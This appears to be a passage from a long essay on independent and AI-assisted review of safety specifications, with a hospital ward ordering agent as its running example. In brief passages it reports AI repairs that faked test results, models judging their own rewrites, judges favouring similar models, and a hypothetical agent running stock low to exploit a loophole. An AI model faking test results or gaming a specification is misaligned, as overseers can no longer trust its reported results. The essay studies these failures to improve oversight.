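The Goddard and Shuttle checkers did the work, but independent reviewers do not always do so. Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up the safety case for the Nimrod type with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

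*The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, calls the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, but the Ministry of Defence's team accepted the work as complete.

QinetiQ was well placed to stop this because it was a separate company and had not written the safety case. But according to the inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, QinetiQ never clarified its role and sent someone who had not been properly briefed to the meeting at which the ministry was to accept the work. It also did not read BAE Systems' reports or check them in any other way, and then supported the decision to sign them off. The inquiry concluded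 that QinetiQ had failed to carry out its role as independent adviser and shared responsibility for the failure of the safety case.

The ministry's team also mishandled the review by failing to appoint an Independent Safety Advisor properly and failing to follow its own safety plan, according to the news report *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the ministry had "outsourced its thinking" along with the document, and that neither it nor QinetiQ asked the intelligent questions that might have exposed the problems. With BAE Systems, the ministry and an outside adviser involved, each could assume that someone else had looked carefully.

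An adviser with no special insight could have opened the reports, counted the open hazards and asked why the ministry was about to call the work finished. It is harder to say whether a diligent adviser would also have identified the risk of the fire that destroyed XV230. Human Factors 101 describes the safety case as largely an "archaeological" exercise in finding old design documents, and an adviser who only compared it with those documents would have repeated its omissions.

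The Nimrod case shows that an organisation chart is poor evidence that a review took place. It can't show how often independent advisers neglect their work, because it is a single case that an inquiry studied because it ended in disaster. The ward's managers should ask an outside reviewer which version of the specification they read, which attacks they tried and what they would need to see before withdrawing an objection. A reviewer who has only attended the meetings will struggle to answer. The same questions apply to AI documents, including the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case.

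### Separation, fresh eyes, effort and expertise

An independent team usually belongs to another organisation, has not seen the text before, adds hours of work, and may know things the authors don't. A hospital with a limited budget would like to know which of these factors helps find defects, because some are much cheaper than others.

Added effort is the hardest explanation to rule out, since the checkers at both Virginia Tech and Goddard worked in addition to the developers. Goddard's laboratory later partly avoided this problem. Coon's *Improving the Software Testing Process* describes how, from 1992, an independent team took over functional testing from the developers, so the testers were not simply additional staff. Nine projects used the new process. But the laboratory also cut functional testing from two phases to one at the same time, and it was testing programs, so even this arrangement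 would not isolate the value of an independent reader of specifications.

The evidence about expertise is somewhat better. Goddard's checkers worked for the same company as the developers and had about as much experience in the same kind of work. If they did cause the large fall in requirements errors, they did so without unusual knowledge or much organisational distance, which makes fresh eyes, extra hours or both the more likely explanation. Different expertise might still have helped with the design errors that spanned several components, where the checkers made no visible difference. Knight and Leveson's results make this plausible, but their study did not compare programmers with different kinds of training.

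None of these studies isolated the effect of organisational separation, so the argument for separation depends mainly on incentives. A reviewer from another organisation may notice no more defects than a colleague would, but be more willing to report them. Counts of reported defects cannot show how many others reviewers noticed but did not report.

A hospital group could separate these effects with a fairly simple experiment. It would plant twenty defects in a ward specification and give many small teams ten hours each to find them, with equal hours removing the effect of added effort. Some teams would consist of pharmacists and others of software engineers. Half of each kind would first watch a recording of the planning meetings, and half would report to the specification's author instead of to an outside body. Afterwards, each reviewer could list in confidence any problems they had left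 out of the report, which would show how much of the benefit of separation comes from candour. The main drawback is that the organisers could plant only the kinds of defect they had already thought of.

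## Can an AI model serve as a reviewer?

An AI model can review a long specification in minutes, can do so repeatedly, and has no financial stake in the launch. A hospital whose only two qualified pharmacists both helped write the specification would have good reason to try one. In autumn 2026, two research teams published large trials of models as specification reviewers. The trials suggest that models are already useful for finding possible defects, but much less reliable at deciding which are real.

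### How VeriSpec searches a model spec

Zhang and colleagues looked for flaws in OpenAI's Model Spec indirectly, by examining the answers of finished models. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) had a model read the document itself. They tried their method, VeriSpec, on the version of 18 August 2026.

The researchers first replaced the names of OpenAI and its models with invented ones, because without this change commercial models often refused to analyse the document in depth. They then divided the text into 405 rules and recorded each rule's level of authority, the situations it covers and what it requires. They kept the rules in ordinary English because a formal language tends to lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must". They also attached to each rule any examples and exceptions from elsewhere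 in the document, which often resolve apparent conflicts.

The 405 rules form more than 80,000 pairs, most of which have nothing to do with each other. Xie and colleagues therefore sorted the rules by topic into 32 units of 5 to 26 rules, and put only rules of equal authority together. As OpenAI (2025) explains in an earlier edition of the Model Spec, an instruction with higher authority overrides one with lower authority, so a clash between levels already has a winner. (It could be the wrong winner, but VeriSpec does not look for that.)

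Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then examined every unit five times. To report a contradiction, it had to describe a concrete situation s in which two rules both apply, explain why no answer could satisfy both (in the earlier notation, P(s) is empty), and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolves the conflict. The five runs yielded 17 reports, which the researchers reduced to 13 candidates by merging duplicates. Two human reviewers judged each candidate independently, discussed their disagreements, and confirmed five. Running the method cost $55.62, excluding the reviewers' time.

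Xie and colleagues gave the same model the same number of attempts with simpler methods:

| What the model received | Had to prove the conflict | Candidates | Confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text, in one prompt | No | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
| Whole text, as a coding agent | No | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |
| Text of one section at a time | Yes | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
| Rules grouped by section | Yes | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
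| Rules grouped by topic | No | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
| Rules grouped by topic (VeriSpec) | Yes | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |

When given the whole text, the model often noticed tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception that resolved it. Reading section by section, it found only the one contradiction whose two rules are in the same section. The burden of proof had its largest effect on the human reviewers' workload. If two people each spend 15 minutes on every candidate, 221 candidates take 110 hours and 13 take six and a half. The difference between three confirmed findings and five could easily be luck.

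Xie and colleagues write that the number of distinct candidates levelled off at the fifth run, but that was the last run, so nobody could see whether the number would have stayed there. The five runs produced 17 reports; if each had found all 13 candidates, there would have been at least 65. At least nine of the 13 came up only once, so a sixth run would probably have found a new candidate.

VeriSpec also checks only for contradictions between two rules at a time, not for loopholes, omissions or wrong aims. Suppose the ward agent must place urgent orders within the hour, must ask the pharmacist about unusual ones, and must never wake the pharmacist at night. The agent can satisfy any two of these rules, but not all three when an urgent and unusual order comes up at 3 a.m. VeriSpec's definition of an inconsistency would not cover that case.

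### A request to comment broken code

One of the confirmed contradictions concerns code. Suppose a user pastes in a function with a missing bracket, asks the assistant to add explanatory comments, and wants only the code back. Under one rule, the assistant must not change anything in a text that the user didn't ask it to change. Under another, code meant for use should typically run without syntax errors. If the assistant adds only the comments, the code won't run, but inserting the bracket would be a change the user didn't ask for. Explaining the problem below the code would be the natural solution, but the user asked for code only, and the guidance on such tasks is that the assistant should leave out its own remarks.

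The assistant could put a warning inside one of the requested comments, but the code still wouldn't run. The best defence of the text is the word "typically", which arguably allows the assistant to leave broken code broken. But a reader can't tell whether this case is an exception, and two people grading a model's answers could reasonably disagree. OpenAI could fix this by adding one sentence that says which rule takes priority.

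Three of the other confirmed cases are similar:

- A local law requires the assistant to omit something and forbids it to mention the omission, while the Model Spec requires it to disclose any omission made for legal reasons.
- A user wants a fictional monologue in favour of slavery, which one rule tells the assistant to write without imposing a point of view and another tells it to condemn.
- A developer wants a bare translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed into a program, while another rule tells the assistant to point out false premises.

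The fifth case is weaker. A parent who has put a child at risk asks for reassurance. One rule says the assistant "may" follow norms of politeness, and another forbids flattery. An assistant that withholds the reassurance complies with both, because the first rule permits politeness but doesn't require it. By VeriSpec's own definition this isn't a contradiction, though it may well be ambiguous whether politeness is an exception to the ban on flattery. Xie and colleagues do not say whether their two reviewers came from outside the team or how often they disagreed. The developers of the Model Spec responded positively to all five reports and began internal discussions, but that is not the same as agreeing that all five are defects.

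The translation case involves guidance that OpenAI had just revised. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the handling of false premises among the points that the August update clarified. The clarification may have created the conflict or left an older one in place. Xie and colleagues tested only the August text, so their results can't show which.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI replaced that text with one organised around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version has an updated chain of command and omits much of the detailed style guidance. It also calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, so a search for the old sentences could miss rules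 that survive. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found many small edits but a similar document overall. It is unconfirmed whether the passages on code survive. The five findings therefore apply to the August text, and someone would have to retest each case on the new one.

Mowshowitz points out that in the rewrite, OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from the root level, the highest, to the user level. The principle used to override any user-level rule it conflicted with. It now has the same authority as those rules, so a reviewer needs to check it against them.

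### Three models that had to agree

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, used models to review thousands of much shorter specifications. They were building a benchmark in which coding agents work through chains of 20 programming requests, each graded by hidden tests. AI models, mainly versions of Claude Opus, had written a specification for each request based on those tests. If a specification left out something the tests required, an agent could follow it correctly and still fail.

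Three models from different developers, GLM-5.2, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, read each specification alongside the existing code and the hidden tests, but without the human programmers' solution. Each model judged whether the specification told a competent engineer everything needed to pass the tests. Cuadron and Gupta accepted a specification only when all three models approved exactly the same text.

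Of 6,688 specifications, 4,989 (74.6 percent) passed immediately. The models made 8,539 complaints about missing requirements in the other 1,699. GPT-5.6 and then Fable 5 rewrote contested specifications, and all three models approved 1,389 of GPT-5.6's rewrites and 70 of Fable 5's. Cuadron and Gupta discarded 62 that remained in dispute. The other 178 contested specifications were lost when their neighbours were discarded, because a chain must have 20 consecutive requests.

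The models differed in strictness. In the first wave, GPT-5.6 rejected 21.5 percent of the specifications, Fable 5 rejected 12.0 percent and GLM-5.2 rejected 10.6 percent. At least one model objected to 25.4 percent, so the other two together objected to only about 4 percent that GPT-5.6 had accepted. If the three verdicts had been independent, at least one model would have objected to about 38 percent. Some overlap is a good sign, because several reviewers should notice a real gap, but it also means that the second and third reviewers added less than independent reviewers would have.

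GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 also voted on specifications they had rewritten, which a human review team would be expected not to allow. Fable 5 belongs to the same family as the Claude Opus models, and GLM-5.2 was the stand-in author when those were unavailable. Cuadron and Gupta did not record which model wrote which specification, so GLM-5.2 may have judged some of its own work too. They looked for signs of harm and found little. Coding agents passed the rewritten specifications about as often as the unchanged ones, and models from the reviewers' families gained no clear advantage from the rewrites. Cuadron and Gupta had prepared a human check of 80 requests but had not yet carried it out.

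All three models approved some faulty specifications, even with the tests in front of them. Cuadron and Gupta later removed 14 chains because a hidden test depended on how the human programmers had written an earlier piece of code, and the specification for that piece did not require it to be written that way.

### Models that miss the same things

Agreement among three reviewers is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Models, like Knight and Leveson's programmers, often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors on multiple-choice questions are substantially correlated, especially among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

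One way to express the problem is to ask how many independent votes a panel is worth. If n reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between those from different families. At 0.34, three reviewers like those in the BOBA audit would be worth about 1.8 votes, and adding more would never bring the total above 1/0.34, or about 2.9. These correlations come from other tasks, so they are only a rough guide to reviewing specifications.

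Choosing models from different families helps, but less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge true and false statements, and measured how often two models accepted the same false one. If the models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, this happens at a rate of

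p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared mistakes rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

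Suppose two AI reviewers of the ward's specification each miss 20 percent of its defects, and their misses have a correlation of 0.36. By the formula, almost 10 percent of the defects get past both reviewers. Replacing one with an equally good model from another family, so that the correlation falls to 0.26, reduces this to about 8 percent. Replacing it with a model that misses only 10 percent, at the original correlation, reduces it to about 6 percent. A hospital that can afford two models should therefore care at least as much about their accuracy as about who made them.

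### Reviewing the document behind the model

A model trained on a specification has already learned some way of interpreting its unclear passages. If training rewarded it for silently fixing broken code, it may read the rule against unrequested changes as if the rule made an exception for such fixes. It is like the nurse who heard in the planning meetings what "unusual" meant. A model that helped draft the text may, like any author, find its own wording clear. It may well do so again in a new session, because starting one removes its record of the drafting but not the habits that produced the wording.

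The developer also chooses which version of the model does the review, writes its instructions and can retrain it if its reviews are too critical. The model therefore has no managerial independence in IEEE 1012's terms.

*Great Models Think Alike* found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. The judges were scoring answers to questions, so the result only suggests that a model might be lenient with a specification from its own family. Xie and colleagues provide a little evidence against such leniency. When they had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra review OpenAI's Model Spec, it produced findings similar to those of Claude Opus 5, at a higher cost. They give no counts, and the invented names may have helped by hiding whose document it was. Still, the result suggests that a developer's own model can find contradictions when it has to prove each one with a case.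 But a model trained to pursue the document's aims is poorly placed to notice if those aims are wrong.

A developer can still learn a lot by asking its own model how it interprets a clause or what it would do in a particular situation. The answers show how training has resolved an ambiguity, which outside reviewers can't learn from the text. The model's role is then much like that of human authors who may answer questions but not judge the findings.

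Content restrictions prevent some models from doing the review. Claude Fable 5.1 blocked most of VeriSpec's requests under Anthropic's restrictions on cyber content, and the BOBA audit lost two chains to a provider's content filter. In effect, the model's provider decides what the reviewer may look at. Such filters are most likely to block passages on hacking and weapons, where a defect could do the most harm. Cuadron and Gupta never counted a blocked request as a vote. Any organisation using AI reviewers should do the same, record the passage as unreviewed, and give it to another model or a person.

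### Finding candidates and closing findings

A false alarm takes up perhaps 15 minutes of a human reviewer's time. Wrongly closing a finding leaves the defect in place, along with a record that someone has dealt with it. A model can therefore be accurate enough to search for defects but not to close findings.

In VeriSpec, Claude Opus 5 argued that each of the 13 candidates was a real contradiction, but the human reviewers rejected eight. The list was still excellent for two people to check, because five of the candidates were real defects. If the model's judgments had been final, OpenAI would have had eight more passages to rewrite for no reason, and each rewrite could have added a new defect.

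The BOBA results also count against using a model as the final judge. Cuadron and Gupta asked coding agents whether a finished program was correct, and the agents were right 53 percent of the time. Judging a program isn't the same as judging a clause, but closing a finding requires a similar decision about whether a repair works. The project also showed the risk of giving the repairer access to the test. GPT-5.6 repaired the software environments for many of the chains, and an automatic check approved the repairs, but some of the repaired environments contained code that faked test results. Cuadron and Gupta dropped all 32 they flagged and moved the check to a separate container.

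A concrete test can be more useful than another opinion. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) studied panels of AI judges that decide whether code is correct. On one pair of benchmarks, adding test results when the vote was close raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4 to 85.6 percent, but using the test results alone gave 87.6 percent. For a specification, the nearest equivalent is to try the reviewer's original case on the repaired text. A model can do most of that work by listing what each clause now permits on the night of the coach crash and checking whether any order satisfies them all. A pharmacist then has to decide whether the hospital would want that order.

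The hospital could adapt Gorbett and colleagues' method to check the model's work with little effort. It could ask the model in one session whether the new wording resolves the conflict, and in another whether it leaves the conflict unresolved. If the model says yes to both, at least one answer is wrong, and the finding should stay open even if nobody knows which. In their experiments, checks of this sort exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the mistakes that two models shared in their written answers. In the remaining cases, the models' answers were wrong but consistent, so passing the check is not enough to close a finding.

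People can read all of 13 candidates, but with 221, a hospital may want a second model to discard the weakest, which amounts to letting it close findings. People should then read a random sample of what it discards, although this gives limited protection. If the model discards 200 candidates and ten of them are real defects, a random sample of 40 will miss all ten about one time in ten.

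## Why at least two passes?

A hospital that has hired independent reviewers, repaired the defects they found and rerun every case should still run a second pass. The reviewers will have missed some defects, and the authors will probably have introduced others while making repairs. A second pass also lets the hospital estimate how many defects remain, which it can't do after only one.

Missed defects are usually the larger problem. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review which found that inspections of code and design documents catch 57 percent of defects on average. Few organisations re-inspect. In a Hewlett-Packard survey that the paper also cites, more than half of the respondents had never re-inspected anything.

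### A repair that rewards low stock

On the night of the coach crash, the ward agent could not both stay within the daily limit and keep morphine in stock. Suppose the authors fix this by adding to clause 1: "The agent may exceed the limit if the stock would otherwise run out." Someone reruns the case, confirms that the agent can now order enough without breaching a clause, and closes the finding.

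The new wording makes the limit depend on something the agent controls. The limit applies if the agent reorders when 30 vials are left, but not if it waits until the last few. Suppose the hospital also scores the agent on delivery charges, and each delivery costs the same whatever its size. The best-scoring policy is then to let the stock fall almost to zero and place one very large order. The original contradiction mattered only in a rare emergency, but the agent could use this loophole every week, and the ward would often be a few vials from running out.

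Rerunning the coach-crash case won't expose this, because the repair handles that case correctly. A reviewer has to reread the revised text and ask what else it now permits.

Software engineers use "re-inspection" for two different activities. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) uses the term for a fresh search of the whole document for defects the first inspection missed, and excludes reviews that focus on the changes. A textbook it cites, by Strauss and Ebenau, uses the term for a review of the changes and whatever depends on them. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a set of mathematics problems for Lean, uses a process close to the textbook's. A repair may address only the reported defect, and the same reviewer then checks that the defect is gone and no new one has appeared. A second pass over a safety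 specification should include both kinds of re-inspection.

### How many defects remain

Let D be the number of defects in the text, p the detection rate, and r the average number of new defects that each repair creates. A pass finds pD defects and misses (1 − p)D. If the authors repair everything the reviewers found, they create rpD new defects, so the number left is

(1 − p)D + rpD = D(1 − p(1 − r)).

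Suppose a specification has 40 defects, each review pass finds half of the defects present, and one repair in ten creates a new defect. The first pass finds 20 and misses 20, and the repairs add 2, which leaves 22. Each further pass reduces the number by 45%. About 12 remain after the second pass, of which about 10 were in the original text and 2 came from repairs. The number falls below one only after the seventh pass.

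The model assumes that every finding is a real defect, that the authors repair every one, and that nobody changes the text for any other reason. It also assumes that new defects are as easy to find as old ones and, least realistically, that p stays the same from pass to pass.

### How often repairs go wrong

The one-in-ten figure for faulty repairs was invented, but researchers have measured comparable rates for software. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes the software consultant Capers Jones as saying that roughly 7 percent of repairs contain a new defect, and over 20 percent do in some very complex, badly structured programs. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied repairs to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. They found that at least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the sampled repairs to released software were incorrect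 and affected users. The figure was 39 percent for concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. An incorrect repair may leave the old bug in place instead of adding a new one, but the bug count is the same either way.

The table puts these rates into the model, again with 40 defects and a detection rate of 50 percent.

| Faulty repairs | Basis | Left after two passes | Passes until fewer than one is left |
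|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Jones's rough average | 11.4 | 6 |
| 10% | Assumed above | 12.1 | 7 |
| 14.8% | Operating systems, low figure | 13.2 | 7 |
| 24.4% | Operating systems, high figure | 15.5 | 8 |
| 39% | Concurrency bugs | 19.3 | 11 |

AI agents make faulty repairs at similar rates. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 41 of 396 repairs by the agent Qwen Code (10.4 percent) broke something that had worked before. In *TensorBench* (2026), between 16 and 37 percent of the patches from several Claude and Codex agents broke at least one existing test, though these patches included changes other than repairs.

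None of these figures comes from a specification. Programmers can run existing tests after a repair, but specification writers usually have only the cases their reviewers wrote down, so ten percent may be optimistic. The repairer's knowledge probably matters too. Yin and colleagues found that 27 percent of the incorrect repairs came from developers who had never worked on the files involved. The equivalent on the ward would be asking someone in the IT department to add an exception to the daily limit without telling them why the limit exists.

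One faulty repair can also lead to another. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes cases where repairing one regression introduced another. Still, better detection reduces the total more than better repair does. With r at 10 percent, raising the detection rate from 50 to 70 percent would cut the number left after two passes from 12.1 to 5.5, whereas perfect repairs with detection still at 50 percent would cut it only to 10.

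### Repairing what was not broken

The model changes if authors also act on false findings. Suppose each pass produces f false findings, and a "repair" to sound text creates new defects at the same rate r. Each pass then adds fr defects, and the total settles at

fr / (p(1 − r)).

With ten false findings per pass and the earlier values of p and r, the total never falls below about 2.2, however many passes the hospital pays for. Ten is plausible, since most of VeriSpec's candidates were false.

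Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon observed an extreme version of this in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026). They repeatedly asked two small language models to fix bugs in short programs, without showing them earlier versions or telling them whether the program worked. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started with correct programs and made one small edit at a time, 29 percent of its turns on a working program broke it, while only 6 percent of its turns on a broken program repaired it. Some runs ended in a loop where the model kept adding and removing the same change.

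Current models are far more capable, but human reviewers could fall into a similar loop. One team might complain that the ward's alert threshold produces thirty alerts a night, so the authors raise it. The next team then finds that split orders get through, so the authors lower it again. A record of past findings and the reasons for each repair makes this less likely.

### Detection rates that do not stay constant

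A first pass tends to find the easy defects and leave the harder ones for the second. Suppose 20 of the 40 defects are easy and 20 are hard, and each pass has an 80 percent chance of finding each easy defect and a 20 percent chance of finding each hard one. The first pass finds half of the 40, as before, but it leaves 4 easy defects and 16 hard ones, so the second pass finds only 32 percent of the remainder. Even with perfect repairs, it would take 14 passes to bring the expected number of remaining defects below one, compared with six if each pass had a 50 percent chance of finding every defect.

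Software defects vary widely in how hard they are to find, at least for AI reviewers. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that different coding agents found in the same programs. Another model had a 5 percent chance of finding a bug that GPT-5.6 Luna missed in all nine of its runs, and an 87 percent chance of finding one that GPT-5.6 Luna found every time.

Later passes can also find more than expected if the reviewers change their method. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) had Claude agents audit 7,152 lines of written instructions for a system of seven cooperating AI agents. Nine passes, with repairs between them, found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. Passes four to eight found all five defects that Calboreanu rated as high-severity. Each was a mismatch between files, which the first two passes could not have found because they examined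 one file at a time. A first pass that compared all the files might have found these defects, but Calboreanu did not test that.

In another project, the number of corrections per pass did not decline before it reached zero. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) had an agent write a specification for a major change to a large program and then check it against the existing code 14 times. The first 13 passes made between 4 and 11 corrections each (some counts are Abenhaïm's estimates), and the last made none. The specification's scope had meanwhile grown from 110 files to 160, so there was more to get wrong. The log of the clean pass is two pages long, while the others are 17 to 42. It may be short simply because there was nothing to report, but a careless pass would also produce an abrupt drop from eight corrections to none.

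### Estimating what both teams missed

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the lake probably holds few other fish. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's use in software inspection to 1992.

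To apply it to a specification, the hospital gives the same version to two teams that work separately. Say they find n₁ and n₂ defects, of which m are the same. If finding a defect is no easier for the second team when the first has found it too, the second team's detection rate is about m/n₁. Its n₂ findings are that share of the total, so the total is

N = n₁n₂ / m.

If the teams find 20 and 18 defects with 9 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 9 = 40. Together they have found 29, so about 11 remain.

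If both teams consist of pharmacists who notice the same kinds of problem, the overlap might rise to 15, and the estimate would fall to 24. The teams would have found 23 different defects, so apparently only one would remain. If the true total is still 40, there are 17 left. The hospital would feel safer than before even though the teams had found fewer defects. The earlier experiments on independence showed that teams with the same training often do miss the same things. Using two runs of the same AI model is especially risky. In *PROBE*, the findings of one GPT-5.6 Luna run typically matched those of another run about six times as well as they matched the bugs that human maintainers had fixed.

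False findings and duplicates, by contrast, make the estimate too high. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains, biologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes misread a sample and record a "ghost" animal that they never catch again, which inflates the population estimate. If each team in the first example also reported five problems that weren't real, the estimate would rise from 40 to 64. The organiser therefore has to confirm the findings and merge duplicates before calculating the estimate.

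El Emam and Laitenberger tested six versions of the method by simulating two inspectors and a document with 30 defects. They recommend Chapman's version,

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1,

which gives 38.9 for the first example and still works when the teams have no findings in common. With able inspectors and only easy defects, its typical estimate was exactly right. But when 20 of the 30 defects were very hard to see, equally able inspectors found about 12, and the typical estimate of the total was only 14. The researchers also checked whether the estimates would correctly trigger a re-inspection when the inspectors had found less than 57 percent of the defects. In that difficult setting, they led to the right decision in only 2 percent of the simulated inspections. In most settings, though, using the estimate was better than never re-inspecting.

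*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) concluded from real inspections that no version of capture-recapture is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that using fewer leads to substantial underestimates. The hospital could improve its data at no extra cost by having each reviewer record their findings before the team meets. Two teams of three would then provide six samples instead of two.

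A simpler method is to ask reviewers what share of the defects they think they have found. El Emam and colleagues tried this with 30 professional software engineers at Bosch Telecom who had been inspecting code. The engineers' median error was zero, so they were not overoptimistic as a group, though individuals could still be far off. Reviewers would probably struggle, however, to allow for a kind of defect they have never thought of.

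Shared blind spots and hard-to-find defects both make the estimate too low. A high estimate based on confirmed findings is therefore a good reason to do another pass, but a low estimate is a poor reason to stop.

### Two teams at once, or one after the other

Two teams that review the same version make two passes, but neither reviews any of the repairs, including the one that encourages the agent to run down the stock. This is the main difference from making repairs between passes, since the number of remaining defects is similar. In the model, two independent teams with a 50 percent detection rate find 30 of the 40 defects between them, and the repairs add 3, which leaves 13. Two passes with repairs in between leave 12.1. A hospital that wants an estimate could use two teams at once, repair what they find, and then have a team review the result.

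Repairing the specification between passes also helps to show which defects the earlier pass missed and which the repairs introduced, if someone sorts the findings. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), an AI reviewer repeatedly examined specifications, plans and task lists for coding agents. Six times, it reported no serious problem in one version and then found one in a revised version. The researchers could not tell how many of these problems the earlier review had missed. For a written specification, the organiser can often find out by testing the old text with the case that exposed the defect. If the case breaks the old version too, the earlier team missed the defect; otherwise, the revision created it.

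This sorting gives a rough estimate of both p and r. If the first pass finds 20 defects and the second finds 10 that were already there, the detection rate is probably about half and the original total about 40. The estimated total also tends to be too low when some defects are harder to find than others. With the 20 easy and 20 hard defects described above, the second pass would find about 6 old ones, and the estimated total would be about 29 instead of 40.

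An early review and a late review count as two passes, but only the clauses in the original draft get reviewed twice. Repairs to the early findings get one review, as does anything the authors add between the two, such as the clause that allows hydromorphone in place of morphine. Repairs to the late findings get none. In the earlier comparison of early and late reviews, doing both left 3.6 defects if the hospital repaired everything. If one repair in ten is faulty, that becomes 4.4, and about 0.6 of these come from unreviewed late repairs. An early and a late review therefore satisfy the two-pass rule for the original draft, but the hospital needs a third pass if the late review leads to substantial changes.

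### When to stop

A specification needs at least two passes, because some repairs would otherwise go unreviewed. Two passes do not guarantee that the text is safe, however. In the model, 12 of the 40 defects remain after the second pass.

Reviewers could instead continue until a pass finds nothing. If k defects remain and each has an independent chance p of discovery, the probability of a clean pass is (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 50 percent, three remaining defects would all escape a single pass one time in eight, but two consecutive passes only about one time in 64. This supports requiring two clean passes in a row, as Abenhaïm did for the program code and Calboreanu recommends for future audits. Both, however, stopped checking their specifications after one clean pass. The rule works much less well for defects that are hard to find. If each has only a 10 percent chance of discovery, three of them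 will all survive two passes more than half the time. A new team with different expertise is then likely to be more useful than another pass by the same team.

A falling number of findings is not a safe reason to stop either, because the last defect may be the worst. Calboreanu's eighth pass found only one problem. One agent wrote a field called "priority_score", but the next agent expected "fix_priority". That could have left the second agent with an empty list and no error message. The ward would have a similar problem if one clause counted morphine in vials and another in boxes of ten.

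### Edits that cancel approval

A stricter rule is that any edit cancels earlier approval. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) includes this rule in a protocol for AI code review. One agent writes a plan or some code, a second reviews it, and a third criticises the review. The text does not change while the reviewer and the critic argue. If the reviewer finds no flaws at the first attempt and the critic immediately agrees, the text is accepted. Otherwise the first agent edits it and the review starts again. Approval of a plan also doesn't count as approval of the code based on it.

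This rule ensures that somebody has reviewed the exact text that goes into use, which a two-pass minimum does not. But it can take a long time: in the model with 40 defects, a clean pass doesn't become more likely than not until about the seventh attempt, and false findings would delay it further. When Qiu and Gill tested the protocol on 500 real software problems, they allowed at most two cycles of review and editing for the plan and two for the code, so an agent could run out of cycles without ever getting a clean review. With the protocol, agents solved 75.2 percent of the problems, compared with 71.6 percent without review, and used about 4.5 times as much text. The experiment tested the whole protocol, so it doesn't show how much the rule about edits contributed. In one case, the reviewer raised a speculative concern, the critic didn't reject it, and the resulting edit broke the solution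 to a problem that a simpler method solved.

Cancelling approval after every change of substance is practical for a short specification like the ward's, because a complete pass takes only hours and almost every clause affects the others. A long model spec needs a more selective rule. The team that formalised the Poincaré conjecture reopened only the reviews that a changed statement affected, which works if someone knows which parts depend on which.

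Authors may also change more than they intended, especially when an AI model makes the edits. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) describes a model that is told to preserve unrelated requirements when it revises specifications, but notes that this instruction does not prevent changes elsewhere. The organiser should therefore use software to compare the two versions before deciding what to reopen. Someone other than the author should also confirm that any supposedly trivial edit is trivial, since replacing "and" with "or" can change who has to approve an order of morphine.

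## Do second passes find enough to justify their cost?

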